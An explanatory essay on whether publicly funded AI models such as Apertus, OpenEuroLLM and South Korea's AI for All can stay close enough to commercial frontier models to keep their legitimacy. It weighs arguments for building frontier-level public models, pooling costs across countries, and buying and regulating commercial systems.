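# Can publicly built AI models stay capable enough to keep their legitimacy?

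## What public AI models are, and why a capability gap might cost them their legitimacy

A public AI model is developed mainly with funding or direction from a public body, such as a state, a public university or a consortium that relies on public grants. Most are large language models, which answer questions, translate and write by predicting text. They use the same kind of technology as the commercial models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but differ in who pays for them and controls their development, and often in how much of the work outsiders can inspect.

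Governments want such models for several reasons. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that many governments worry about depending on systems whose training data and values come from abroad and which often work poorly in local languages. Antoine Bosselut, a co-founder of the Swiss model Apertus, worries that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut Switzerland off overnight (Swissinfo, *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*). Advocates also make a democratic argument. The Public AI Network (2024) wants AI that everyone can afford to use, that the public ultimately controls and that nobody can later take private. It predicts that people will trust AI built this way and adopt it faster.

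In early December 2026 the main efforts stand at quite different stages:

- Switzerland's federal institutes of technology and national supercomputing centre released Apertus 1.5 in July and plan version 2.0 for 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*
- South Korea will open a free national service, AI for All, on 15 December, as reported in The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026).
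- The EU-funded consortium OpenEuroLLM released its first official model on 3 December, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Prelude 9B*, warns that it is not yet a chat assistant.
- Singapore's SEA-LION project adapts existing models, Apertus among them, to Southeast Asian languages.
- In the United States the National Deep Inference Fabric gives researchers shared access to models that others have built, an example that Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count as public AI.

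These projects include national models and public options. A national model is one that a government sponsors as its country's own, whether public institutions or private firms build it. South Korea's are the clearest case. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) reports that the science ministry picked three consortia, each led by a large private company, from six applicants. The government will supply them with 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips this year and help with service costs later. A public option, by contrast, is a service. Alstott and Sitaraman's *Introduction* defines it as something government provides alongside a similar private good, as public schools exist alongside private ones. People are free to use or ignore it.

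One project can fit more than one of these descriptions. AI for All comes close to being a public option that runs on national models. Apertus is a public model, but its makers offer it mainly as a foundation for others to build on. *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) handles such overlaps by placing projects on a "gradient of publicness", according to how accessible they are, what ends they serve and who controls them. The distinction between a model and a service matters here because citizens can stop using a chatbot within a week, but it is less clear what abandoning a downloadable model would mean when the people who download it are mostly developers.

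### Openness, training and inference

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen, but its training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model, such as Apertus, also comes with its training code and either its training data or enough documentation to rebuild the data. Tan and colleagues compare open weights to a finished artifact without its blueprint, because researchers can observe what the model does but cannot trace why or verify its maker's safety claims.

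This difference matters a great deal when people are asked to trust a model because of its provenance, meaning who built it, with what data and money, under which rules, and whether outsiders can check any of it. If only the weights are released, outsiders must take the maker's word on most of those questions. But Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, the body behind SEA-LION, told Swissinfo that a truly open-source developer has to forgo some data, and that performance suffers as a result. Full openness, which gives people grounds to trust a public model, may therefore also contribute to its capability gap.

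Training is the computation that makes a model. Engineers repeatedly feed the model text and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. Even OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, a small model with about 9 billion parameters, was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) using 1,024 graphics chips on the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but needs further rounds of training to learn to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

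Inference is the computation that answers each request. Training costs money once per version, whereas inference costs money every day, and more as usage grows. Ordinary open-source software is cheap to host, so a volunteer project can give it away almost indefinitely, but a large model needs graphics chips for as long as people use it. Tan and colleagues therefore call weights on their own "inert". If a government trains a good model but doesn't provide the computing to run it, most of its citizens can't use it.

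### What "months behind" means

The frontier is the set of most capable models available to users at a given date, and a capability gap is how far one model trails another. The gap can be measured as a difference in test scores, or as the time between the frontier first reaching a score and the trailing model matching it. For example, if a public model released in December 2026 scores 70 on a test, and the frontier first reached 70 in December 2025, the public model is twelve months behind, regardless of what the leading model scores now.

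The score gap between public and frontier models can change even when the time lag does not. If the frontier gains one point a month, a twelve-month lag amounts to 12 points. If progress then doubles in speed and the lag stays at twelve months, the gap grows to 24 points. Near the top of a test, the gap shrinks because both models approach full marks, though the lag may be as long as ever.

It is therefore hard to interpret a figure for the gap without knowing the test behind it. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that AI for All would be almost 90 per cent as good as some foreign paid services, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026), which mentions no test. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works with Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1.0 of the model was already around two years behind the best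 American models when it launched. That is a practitioner's estimate, and the Apertus team has since replaced that version. Neither figure shows whether the gap matters for a given job, because a model two years behind in programming may still translate a residence permit perfectly well.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Legitimacy here means what entitles a public body to spend everyone's money on something that not everyone wants. The standard vocabulary comes from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), he asks what could give people a moral duty to accept collective decisions that go against their preferences, and he finds two kinds of answer in Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Under input legitimacy, or government *by* the people, a decision is binding because it came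 from the citizens' own preferences. Under output legitimacy, or government *for* the people, it is binding because it serves their common interest by dealing with problems that they cannot solve alone, through markets or through voluntary cooperation.

*Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to consultation.

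Scharpf's theory applies to public AI models, even though he was writing about states and nobody has a duty to obey a chatbot. His definition covers decisions that governments carry out with resources taken from the members of the community, and taxpayers fund a public model whether or not they use it. Input legitimacy would mean that citizens or their representatives chose to build the model and had a say in what it is for and which values guide its answers. Throughput legitimacy would depend on things like published training data, outside audits and a working route for complaints. Output legitimacy would depend on how well the model serves people. The dispute over capability gaps is mostly about whether good governance, which the first two kinds of legitimacy concern, can make up for a model performing worse than its rivals.

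In a later article in German, Scharpf wrote that he would now give output legitimacy priority over input legitimacy, because government is justified by solving problems that individuals and markets cannot. If he is right, a model that does nothing useful has a weak claim to public money, even if it is carefully governed.

The usual way to judge whether a public model is useful in this sense is to count its users. A free service has no sales to show that people value it, so use is the nearest substitute, and the number of users is easy to present to a parliament. The natural measure for a national service is reach, the share of the population that uses it at least once in a given period. For downloadable models, people mostly cite downloads. Tan and colleagues cite them to argue that open models without rich corporate backers struggle. They report that in late January 2026 one of Meta's Llama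 models had 6 million downloads a month on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, while a comparable version of OLMo, a fully open model from a non-profit developer, had 170,000.

Use is only a rough proxy, though, and downloads are an even rougher one. When Apertus had passed four million downloads, its community lead told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 external deployments. There may be many more he has not heard of, but downloads and deployments clearly measure different things. Scharpf's test is also stricter than popularity. A free public chatbot that duplicated what companies already give away could have millions of users without solving any problem the market had left unsolved. Romansh has few speakers and little commercial appeal, so a model that handled it well could have a good claim to support despite a tiny audience.

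### The argument in four premises

The case against the durability of public models runs as follows:

1. Users compare a public model with commercial ones, and they leave if it trails.
2. A public model needs wide use to justify its funding.
3. Public bodies cannot keep up with the frontier.
4. Trust in the maker does not make up for the gap.

If all four hold, a public model will fall behind and lose its users. Without users, it will lose its claim to public money and any legitimacy it had at launch.

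A feedback effect would also speed up this process. Developers improve models partly by studying how people use them, and Tan and colleagues point out that this data mostly stays inside the companies that run popular services, which gives those companies a compounding advantage. A public model that loses users also loses some of the data that could help it catch up. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that the Apertus team had no direct feedback from real-world use until September 2026, a year after the first release, when the Swiss company Proton began offering the model in its assistant Lumo.

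The argument holds only if all four of its premises are true, and any one of them could be false while the others are true, so it is more fragile than it may look. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent. The premises are not really independent, though, and public models could also lose support for other reasons, such as a scandal or a budget crisis.

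Users may stay with a model that trails the frontier if it is good enough for what they need. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026) describes a small open model, far behind the frontier, that runs on an agency's own machines. The model's developers tested it against the commercial chatbot that a national public agency already offers for questions about public services, and concluded that it was a viable replacement. This is one narrow task, and general-purpose assistants face a harder comparison, but it shows how public models could fall behind in general capability without losing users.

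The claim that funding depends on wide use is partly a value judgement, so usage figures cannot settle it. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell, Sitaraman and Alstott distinguish "competitive" public options, which have to win customers from private rivals, from "baseline" ones, which guarantee a minimum level of service and can succeed even if most people buy something better. A government might also fund a model as insurance against losing access to other models, much as it pays for fuel reserves it hopes never to use.

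The evidence so far mostly suggests that public models will struggle to keep up. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that building a frontier model domestically is out of reach for most countries that try, and Tan and colleagues, who advocate public AI, concede that the European models remain unremarkable compared with model families like Qwen and DeepSeek. But Tan and colleagues also cite the non-profit group LAION, which used publicly funded supercomputers to train models that link images or sounds with text. At release, these matched or beat similar models from closed laboratories, though they were narrower systems than today's assistants. Public bodies can also avoid much of the competition by adapting models that others have released, as SEA-LION does.

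Martin Jaggi, a professor at the Swiss institute EPFL who works on Apertus, told the broadcaster RTS that there are two benchmarks, performance and the trust people have in a model, and that his team is trying to build trust through complete transparency. If enough people weigh the two as he does, a public model could trail in performance for years and still keep its users. But what people say about trust in a survey may be a poor guide to which assistant they use when they have work to do.

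## The case for a public model close to the frontier

If people abandon public models that trail commercial ones, governments could either stop building them or build better ones. Sieker and colleagues argue for better ones in their white paper for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They want governments to ensure that there is always at least one fully open model nearly as capable as the best proprietary systems.

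### One model for others to build on

The May 2025 white paper calls a public model close to the frontier a "capstone model", and much of its case for building one concerns developers. Few teams outside the large companies can afford to train a big model from scratch, so most start with one that someone else has released. Some train it further on their own data. Others use distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a large "teacher". At the time, the main starting points were open-weight models from companies such as Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A hospital that builds on one of these can't check its training data and has no say over whether there will be a next version.

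A strong model with published training data would make those checks possible. It would also tend to improve the smaller models that developers train on its outputs. On this reasoning, a public model could justify its funding through the products built on it, even if few citizens used it directly. But it would have to be good enough for developers to choose it over Qwen or DeepSeek, which they can already download for free.

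Sieker and colleagues propose three measures to get there:

- **Open models.** Governments should fund fully open models and the software around them. France's national AI strategy, for example, committed €32 million to the machine-learning library scikit-learn and related tools.
- **Public compute.** Open projects should get time on public supercomputers, on conditions such as publishing their results. Without more of it, the authors see a growing risk that open models will fall too far behind.
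- **Talent.** Grants, training and new institutes should produce people who can build and adapt models. Small countries may gain most from this, because they can adapt a good open model even if they could never train one.

They add that the money must cover running the capstone for the long term as well as training it.

Their gradient of publicness, which places projects by access, purpose and control, is meant to help governments decide what to fund. It has six levels:

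| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components that companies release openly | PyTorch, a programming framework from Meta |
| 2 | Company-run infrastructure that also serves public ends | Hugging Face |
| 3 | Public computing | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Components provided as public goods | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings |
| 5 | Complete open systems that rely on commercial computing | OLMo |
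| 6 | Complete systems with public data, models and computing | Alia, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center |

Capability does not affect this ranking. Alia is at the top because a public research centre trained it on its own supercomputer, and it would stay there however badly it performed. OLMo ranks lower because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, used Google's computing. A public body that rents the best commercial chips might therefore close its capability gap but fall in the ranking. Governments that want both a capable model and a high ranking will sometimes have to choose between them.

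A public model can stay near a moving frontier only if somebody keeps paying for new versions. Yet Sieker and colleagues also warn that large models go out of date quickly, which makes it hard to justify big public investments in competing directly with companies, and that public bodies should stay out of an "expensive race" for the largest models. They try to resolve this tension by asking for one capstone instead of many, accepting it from any country as long as it meets open-source standards, and funding small specialised models alongside it. This would reduce the bill for each government, but whoever supplies the capstone would still have to bear most of the expense of keeping it near the frontier.

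### A standard that private firms must beat

A different argument starts from citizens and markets. It applies Sitaraman and Alstott's theory of the public option to AI. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), an American think tank, recommends public options for needs as varied as childcare, electric vehicles and banking. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has pressed the case for AI, and Schneier (2024), in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, expects three main benefits from federally funded models:

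- Everyone would have access to the technology, as they do to public roads and the post.
- Companies would have to match or exceed a baseline of price, quality and ethical development in order to compete.
- The public would have a say in design, including whether to train on copyrighted works and who gets access when computing runs short.

Schneier does not want public models to replace corporate AI, and both small businesses and large companies could build on the public models. Sanders and Schneier (2026) returned to the subject in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the state take stock in AI companies. They did not reject his plan outright, but thought there were better ways to reach his goals.

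The benefit of a public model that depends most on its capability is the baseline it sets for private firms. Suppose a user values a company's paid assistant at $30 a month and a rival company's free chatbot at $20. The first company can charge up to $10, because above that the user does better with the free chatbot. If a government launches a free public model that the user values at $25, the most the company can charge falls to $5. But if the user values the public model at only $15, the limit stays at $10, because the rival's chatbot is still the better free alternative.

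The effect can also disappear without the public model getting worse. If the free commercial chatbot improves until the user values it at $26, a public model still worth $25 no longer restrains anyone. A standard-setting public option therefore has to keep improving at least as fast as the free services, though it doesn't have to match the best paid ones.

The same reasoning applies to ethical standards. People put up with advertising or data collection if these bother them less than switching to a weaker assistant would. The larger the capability gap, the more a company can ask its users to tolerate. A public model might still influence the rules by showing legislators that a developer can train a model without unlicensed books. But if that model is much weaker, companies can reply that it is weaker because it was trained without them.

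The other two benefits depend less on staying close to the frontier. A model that lags behind is still useful to people who have no other, though that matters less where companies offer free versions. Public control over design doesn't depend on capability, but it only affects people who use the model or products based on it.

Part of the case for a public option rests on use by government rather than by the general public. In *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, Sitaraman and Pascal argue that the US government should own data centres, train its own models and hire the people to do it. They argue that even a system reserved for government use would discipline private suppliers, because agencies could do the work themselves if a contractor's offer was poor. That threat is credible only if the government's model is capable enough for the work.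 They also argue that a government system would protect the state from depending on one company or person, a danger they illustrate with Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

Sitaraman and Pascal also give a reason for reaching the frontier itself. They argue that if the most advanced models may be catastrophically dangerous, officials and independent researchers need the means to build and test them, and people who answer to the public should be the first to encounter them. This reason would hold even if no citizen ever used a government chatbot. A secret model in a classified facility could also meet this need, though it would be close to the opposite of an open capstone. Sitaraman and Pascal deliberately leave aside the dispute over open and closed models, so people who agree that the state should have a frontier model may still disagree a good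 deal about what kind.

### Why scattered grants and free weights fall short

Public money already pays for many models, but none is near the frontier. Tan and colleagues, in their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attribute this to splitting limited resources among too many projects. European teams used grants of computing time to train separate models for languages such as French, Finnish and Norwegian. Several worked well for their languages, but no project had enough computing power for a frontier model.

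Splitting the budget between teams does more damage than it might seem to, because developers can't simply combine small models into a better one afterwards. A model generally improves as its makers put more data and computing into it. Six teams with a sixth of the budget each will produce six modest models, and their total cost may be close to the cost of one much better model.

Tan and colleagues see European projects moving towards broad multilingual models instead. OpenEuroLLM brings together 20 institutions and has received more than 10 million hours of graphics-chip time on four large public systems. That equals roughly 1,140 chips running day and night for a year.

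Their other main point is about the cost of running a model after its release. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded. Model weights come close to meeting this definition, but the computing power needed to run them does not. Tan and colleagues compare the result to a library with a catalogue so large that ordinary readers can't find a book without hiring a private guide.

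Tan and colleagues think this problem is getting worse. Companies now sell assistants that search the web, use other software and come with guarantees of reliable service, but a downloaded model has none of these until someone adds them. User feedback also stays scattered among the many organisations that run their own copies. So they want governments to fund inference, further training and data as well as the initial training.

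Companies already release good open-weight models that hosting firms run cheaply, but Tan and colleagues argue that these arrangements can end at any time. They cite reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's Llama family, and note that Alibaba withdrew free access to its programming tool Qwen Code in April 2026. These are fair examples of how little control the public has over what companies give away. But the main public alternative they describe, the non-profit Public AI Inference Utility, runs Apertus on donated computing, which donors could also withdraw.

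It is less clear how much money they are asking for. They say governments need not divert funds from other priorities, and that the money already spent on AI should serve the public better. That makes the proposal easier to accept, but existing budgets may not cover the cost of a model near the frontier.

### Klein's public agenda

Ezra Klein argues in a New York Times column of 31 May 2026, *We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands*, that policy debate has concentrated on preventing harm and paid too little attention to what AI could do for society. He proposes a publicly controlled model at frontier level, according to a machine-written summary on the blog New Savanna, *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026). His agenda also includes subsidised computing for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, AI that helps citizens deal with government services, and guaranteed purchases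 of AI solutions to public problems, modelled on the American Covid vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed.

Klein argues persuasively that public benefits need deliberate investment. According to the summary, he cites AI's success in predicting the shapes of proteins, which relied on the Protein Data Bank, a resource supported by public money since the 1970s. This is a strong argument for public datasets but a much weaker one for state ownership of the model, since private laboratories can also learn from public data. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) attacked the proposal within a week, mainly by questioning the government's competence to carry it out.

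The United States could also acquire a frontier model without building one. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) suggests taking over the two companies if investors abandon them. This would close the capability gap immediately, but it depends on a financial collapse, and few other countries have a frontier company to take over.

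### Pooling money across countries

For most other countries, advocates of a frontier model recommend sharing the cost. The usual precedents are CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that European states jointly fund, and Airbus, which European governments created to compete with Boeing. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) addresses "middle powers" such as Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. Public AI (2025), which launched the brief, points out that such countries already spend billions on separate national strategies and still struggle to matter at the frontier. The proposed remedy is an international laboratory with public and private partners, which Taylor and Tan say would pre-train a family of open base models using energy, computing, data and talent that its members coordinate.

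*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar proposal. The group of 29 behind it includes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The Paris Peace Forum's summary puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5. On those figures, everyone outside the United States and China has about a tenth of the total. Even if they pooled all of it, they could not match American capacity, though a single model needs only a small part of that capacity. The blueprint seems to take this limit into account. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's summary, it combines pooled pre-training with research in areas where matching rivals' scale matters less, and identifies an opening in industries that need especially reliable AI.

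Pooling already works on a small scale. In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan describe how requests to Apertus may go to computers in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore or Australia, some public and some owned by companies such as Amazon. But inference is much easier to share than training. Each request can go to whichever site has room, whereas the chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly and usually sit together in one place. A joint laboratory would have to decide which member hosts the machines, and the other members would have to pay for them.

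The main objection to pooling is that it slows decisions and splits control. Members would have to agree on languages, training data, safety limits and staff while commercial rivals went ahead. Tan and colleagues accept that public technology projects have often been slow and prone to capture by special interests. They reply that good design can prevent this, and cite CERN, the European Research Council and the web standards body W3C as institutions that resist capture and reward quality. In their version of an Airbus for AI, many national bodies would each operate as a public utility within a common structure.

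Shared control may be the easier half of the objection to answer. If the members build only the base model together and release it openly, each can train its own version, and a country that loses a vote still has a copy. Sieker and colleagues, who also favour the Airbus approach, add that separate national programmes duplicate work and leave resources idle.

The advocates have a weaker answer on speed. Taylor and Tan advise countries to start where their self-interest outweighs the trouble of cooperating, and their *AI Multilateralism* offers a 36-month plan for a small coalition. But the plan covers pilot projects in green energy trade, valuing nature and monitoring biological threats, none of which requires a model that keeps up with the frontier. CERN shows that countries can run an excellent laboratory together for decades, but it doesn't have to release a better collider every few months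 to keep its users. Airbus faced a strong competitor, but it had decades to catch up, in an industry where a successful design sells for many years. A coalition that took three years to match today's best models would start three years behind the frontier.

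## The case for buying and regulating instead of building

Some critics think governments should buy AI models from the leading companies instead of building their own. Jeremy Nighohossian, an economist at the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, accepts in the Washington Examiner that government should use AI tools, but thinks it should no more develop its own than build an operating system or a phone.

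The case rests on three claims: the state is too slow, the money has better uses, and a chatbot under state control is dangerous in itself. These claims need different kinds of evidence, and the first, if true, weakens the third. If a government chatbot would be obsolete before anyone finished it, as Nighohossian predicts, few people would choose to use it and it could do little to steer public opinion, so state control is mainly a worry if public models succeed.

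### Pay, machines and budgets

Nighohossian points to the government's record with software. The US tax agency needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that has almost disappeared from private industry, and the health-insurance site Healthcare.gov failed at launch after years of preparation. But private contractors built most of that site, so its failure is at least as much evidence against public purchasing as against public building.

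Glenn Lockwood's October 2024 post, *A critique of the call for public AI*, is a line-by-line reply to Sitaraman and Pascal's Vanderbilt paper. Lockwood worked on government supercomputers as a contractor before moving into commercial AI infrastructure. Sitaraman and Pascal hope that public AI would attract "more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood thinks no such people exist in this field, because the government would have to pay its AI experts more than the president to compete with industry. Even then, he doubts that ambitious researchers would tolerate decisions by consensus and managers who can do little about poor performers.

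Lockwood's next objection is that public supercomputers are far less resilient than commercial ones. This matters because a training run can last for weeks or months, and a fault in one part can interrupt all of it. He would like to see a government laboratory train a trillion-parameter model to completion, instead of running a few steps and writing a paper about it. He also warns that if Congress fails to pass a budget, a public data centre's expensive chips could sit idle for weeks, in an industry where he considers six-month-old ideas out of date.

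Lockwood wants the state to keep a role in computing. He prefers the way the US Department of Energy already works, where a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and companies such as IBM and HPE build its machines. He rejects the claim that contracting is slower than doing the work in-house, and attributes delays in supercomputing to the difficulty of building something for the first time. But he calls developing models in direct competition with the largest AI companies "not tractable, full stop".

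Lockwood says he is not an expert in AI or policy, and his post offers experience but no measurements. Some of his points apply mainly to the United States, since few other countries shut down their government over a late budget. Public supercomputers can also complete training runs, such as the one for OpenEuroLLM's Prelude 9B, though that model has roughly a hundredth of the parameters in Lockwood's challenge. His argument is much stronger against a public model at the frontier than against public training in general.

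### Three assistants that governments built for their staff

Several governments have built AI assistants for their own employees, which gives some evidence on whether public teams can keep up.

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built Redbox. It could summarise documents, draft briefings and answer questions. The eventual aim was to give every civil servant access, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. According to DSIT's *Redbox*, the official transparency record, the team built it because departments had no access to Copilot or ChatGPT, and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. Redbox let officials choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in a setting secure enough for sensitive papers. Its developers described it as "the thinnest possible wrapper" around those models.

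Redbox had 2,000 users in February 2025 and was gaining about 150 a week. It peaked at 5,330, according to *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the UK government's October 2025 release announcing the end of development. The Incubator's own page, *Building better government*, puts the figure at over 6,000, perhaps because it counts everyone who ever had access. Both give much the same reason for stopping: companies had begun to offer secure assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, often within software deals that the government already had. Also in October 2025, the British tax authority began rolling out 32,000 Copilot licences, about six times Redbox's peak number of users, according to Horton (2025) in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*.

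The US Air Force's NIPRGPT was much bigger. The Air Force Research Laboratory released it in June 2024 as an experiment on the military's unclassified network. It gained 80,000 users in three months and eventually 700,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, a spokesperson described it as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated with the laboratory's help. The Air Force had planned to close it in 2026 but did so on 31 December 2025, three weeks after the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial assistants. The Air Force secretary, quoted by ExecutiveGov, said the aim was to phase out older AI systems and simplify what staff use.

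France's Albert had a less definite end. In April 2024 DINUM, the state's digital directorate, presented it as a sovereign, free and open tool made by and for public employees. The government soon announced that Albert would become the standard assistant for all of them. Two years later, three state inspectorates found that this roll-out "has not materialised" (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026, *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*). The name survives in Albert-API, a shared interface that gives agencies access to AI models.

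France turned to a private supplier for its next attempt. DINUM (2025) agreed with the French company Mistral to test its proprietary models until June 2026, on dedicated servers run with the cloud provider Outscale. The resulting AI Assistant went to 10,000 staff. According to Creative Collaboration's *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot* (2026), the prime minister announced another €655 million for AI in June 2026, and the main item was a single sovereign chatbot for the whole civil service.

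Slowness doesn't explain what happened to Redbox or NIPRGPT. The Redbox team typically released a new version more than once a week, and Britain's trade department had its own copy running within a month. Redbox reached officials before their departments had a commercial equivalent. Its weakness was distribution, since Microsoft could add an assistant to programs that officials already used all day. The criticism of slowness fits Albert better, but DINUM spent only €8.7 million on AI from 2023 to 2025, so lack of money may explain just as much.

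These cases are also weak evidence that people abandon an inferior public model. Managers closed Redbox and NIPRGPT, and both ran on models that companies had trained. None of the three teams trained a large model from scratch, so their record tests public products and has little bearing on Lockwood's argument about training. Not all such tools close, either. Cunéo and colleagues describe Pair in Singapore and Kipitz in Germany as working government platforms.

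Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026) explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that an offshoot of Redbox also survived, because the trade department kept developing its copy after the Incubator retired the original code in December 2025. It now offers specific tools in place of a blank chat box. One checks submissions to ministers and another gathers information on companies from internal databases, and Microsoft has little reason to build either.

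### Better uses for the money

Even a government that could build a frontier model might get more from spending the money elsewhere. Nighohossian points out that it would have to compete with the best-financed companies in history for scarce chips and engineers. Politicians would add to the cost by fighting over where to put the data centre, or by insisting on union labour or American equipment.

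A company can spread the cost of training a model over banks, hospitals and dozens of governments, whereas a state that trains a model for its own services pays all of it. Governments that buy still face the high price of chips and engineers, because suppliers pass it on, but they share it with other customers. Lockwood adds that most of the spending on a state-built model would go on duplicating infrastructure. Only a small part would go on applications that help veterans or benefit claimants, and a government can build those on somebody else's model.

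Britain's experience supports him. Engineers who had worked on Redbox moved to narrower tools in the same family, which includes Consult, a program that uses OpenAI's technology to sort responses to public consultations. Consult grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. On a standard measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of human experts, who scored 0.74 against each other. The government estimates that staff spend 75,000 working days a year sorting consultation responses, at a cost of about £20 million.

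This is good evidence that cheap applications can be worth paying for. It doesn't show that a public model would be a waste, because nobody has compared the two, and a country can pay for both. Lockwood's own argument also leaves some room for public models, since he says the state has led innovation where companies saw no profit, as with the moon landings and nuclear weapons. By that standard, a government should avoid general assistants, which companies already sell, but it might reasonably fund a model for a language or public task that companies neglect.

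### The danger of a state chatbot

The makers of any model have to decide which sources it trusts and which values guide its answers. Nighohossian fears that whoever holds power would take over those decisions, and that a government model might favor the Wall Street Journal under one president and the New York Times under another. Lockwood also scorns the idea that a public system would be free of powerful private interests, given how American politicians finance their campaigns. Sitaraman and Pascal do acknowledge the state's record of spying on civil rights leaders and collecting data in bulk, and they ask for strict privacy rules and independent oversight.

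This objection would apply even if the state built an excellent model on time and within budget. Nighohossian gives no example of a democratic government slanting a chatbot, so the objection is a prediction, but governments have an obvious incentive to do it. The risk depends on the project. Any government would be tempted to slant a chatbot that most citizens rely on for news. A staff tool for summarising documents would be much less useful for propaganda, and a fully open model would be harder to slant without outsiders noticing.

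Buying reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because a government can still add its own instructions to a model it has bought and, if it is an important customer, ask the supplier for changes.

### Exit rights, audits and duties on providers

A government that buys AI needs some protection against its suppliers. Cunéo and colleagues recommend standard contract clauses for all French public bodies. These would cover documentation, audits, a traceable record of what the system did, data ownership and "reversibility", meaning the ability to leave a supplier.

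Leaving an assistant is difficult because, over a year of use, an agency builds up things like uploaded files, past conversations and staff routines inside it. An exit clause can oblige the supplier to hand these over in a form that a competitor's product can read. NIPRGPT's users had no such protection and lost their chat histories and workspaces when it closed. DefenseScoop found that the Air Force had given them no tool for exporting their work. Public operation evidently doesn't guarantee that people can leave a tool easily.

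Contracts protect only the buyer, so citizens who use commercial assistants at home depend on duties that the law places on every provider. The EU's AI Act, for instance, treats many systems that decide who gets benefits, schooling or jobs as high-risk and subjects them to requirements such as human oversight.

Both kinds of protection need officials who can tell whether a supplier is complying. This complicates the critics' case, because Lockwood's argument about pay applies to auditors as well as to people who train models. An audit team can be far smaller than a laboratory, so the problem is probably easier to solve, but it remains. Nighohossian thinks the public is right to doubt that government can regulate AI. If he is right, his advice to buy would leave the state relying heavily on competition between suppliers.

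The Pentagon now buys from competing companies through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. By September 2026 the department had added ChatGPT and Grok, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. If one company raises its price or falls behind, the department can move people to another. But a defence official quoted in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". Stovepiped products don't share data or work together, so each one becomes harder to leave the longer people use it.

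Suppose a rival offers the same service for £100 less per employee per year, but retraining staff and rebuilding their routines would cost £300 each. Over a three-year contract, the savings would only cover the cost of switching, so the current supplier can overcharge by almost £100 a year and keep the customer. If an exit clause cut the switching cost to £60, the supplier could overcharge by only about £20 a year.

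### Bargaining without a substitute

Sitaraman and Pascal respond to the case for buying by arguing that a government gets good terms only if it could do the work itself. That claim seems too strong if the only concern is price, because a second commercial supplier can keep prices down as well as a public model can, if switching is cheap. The argument is more convincing when every supplier might fail the government at once.

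Lockwood doubts that a major technology company would withhold a critical service from the US government over a political disagreement. He asks when one has ever done so, and argues that the damage to its business would outlast any president. Other countries face the risk that Washington could order American companies to stop serving them. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, but read these promises as an admission that the companies' "sovereign" products remain exposed to American law. Microsoft also lets customers hold their own encryption keys, which prevents it from reading their data but not from shutting off the service.

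Building a model doesn't fully solve this problem either. Kazakhstan waited much longer than planned for its first supercomputer because of American export controls on Nvidia's chips. A country that trains its own model on imported chips still depends on the United States, though it can keep using the chips and the model it already has.

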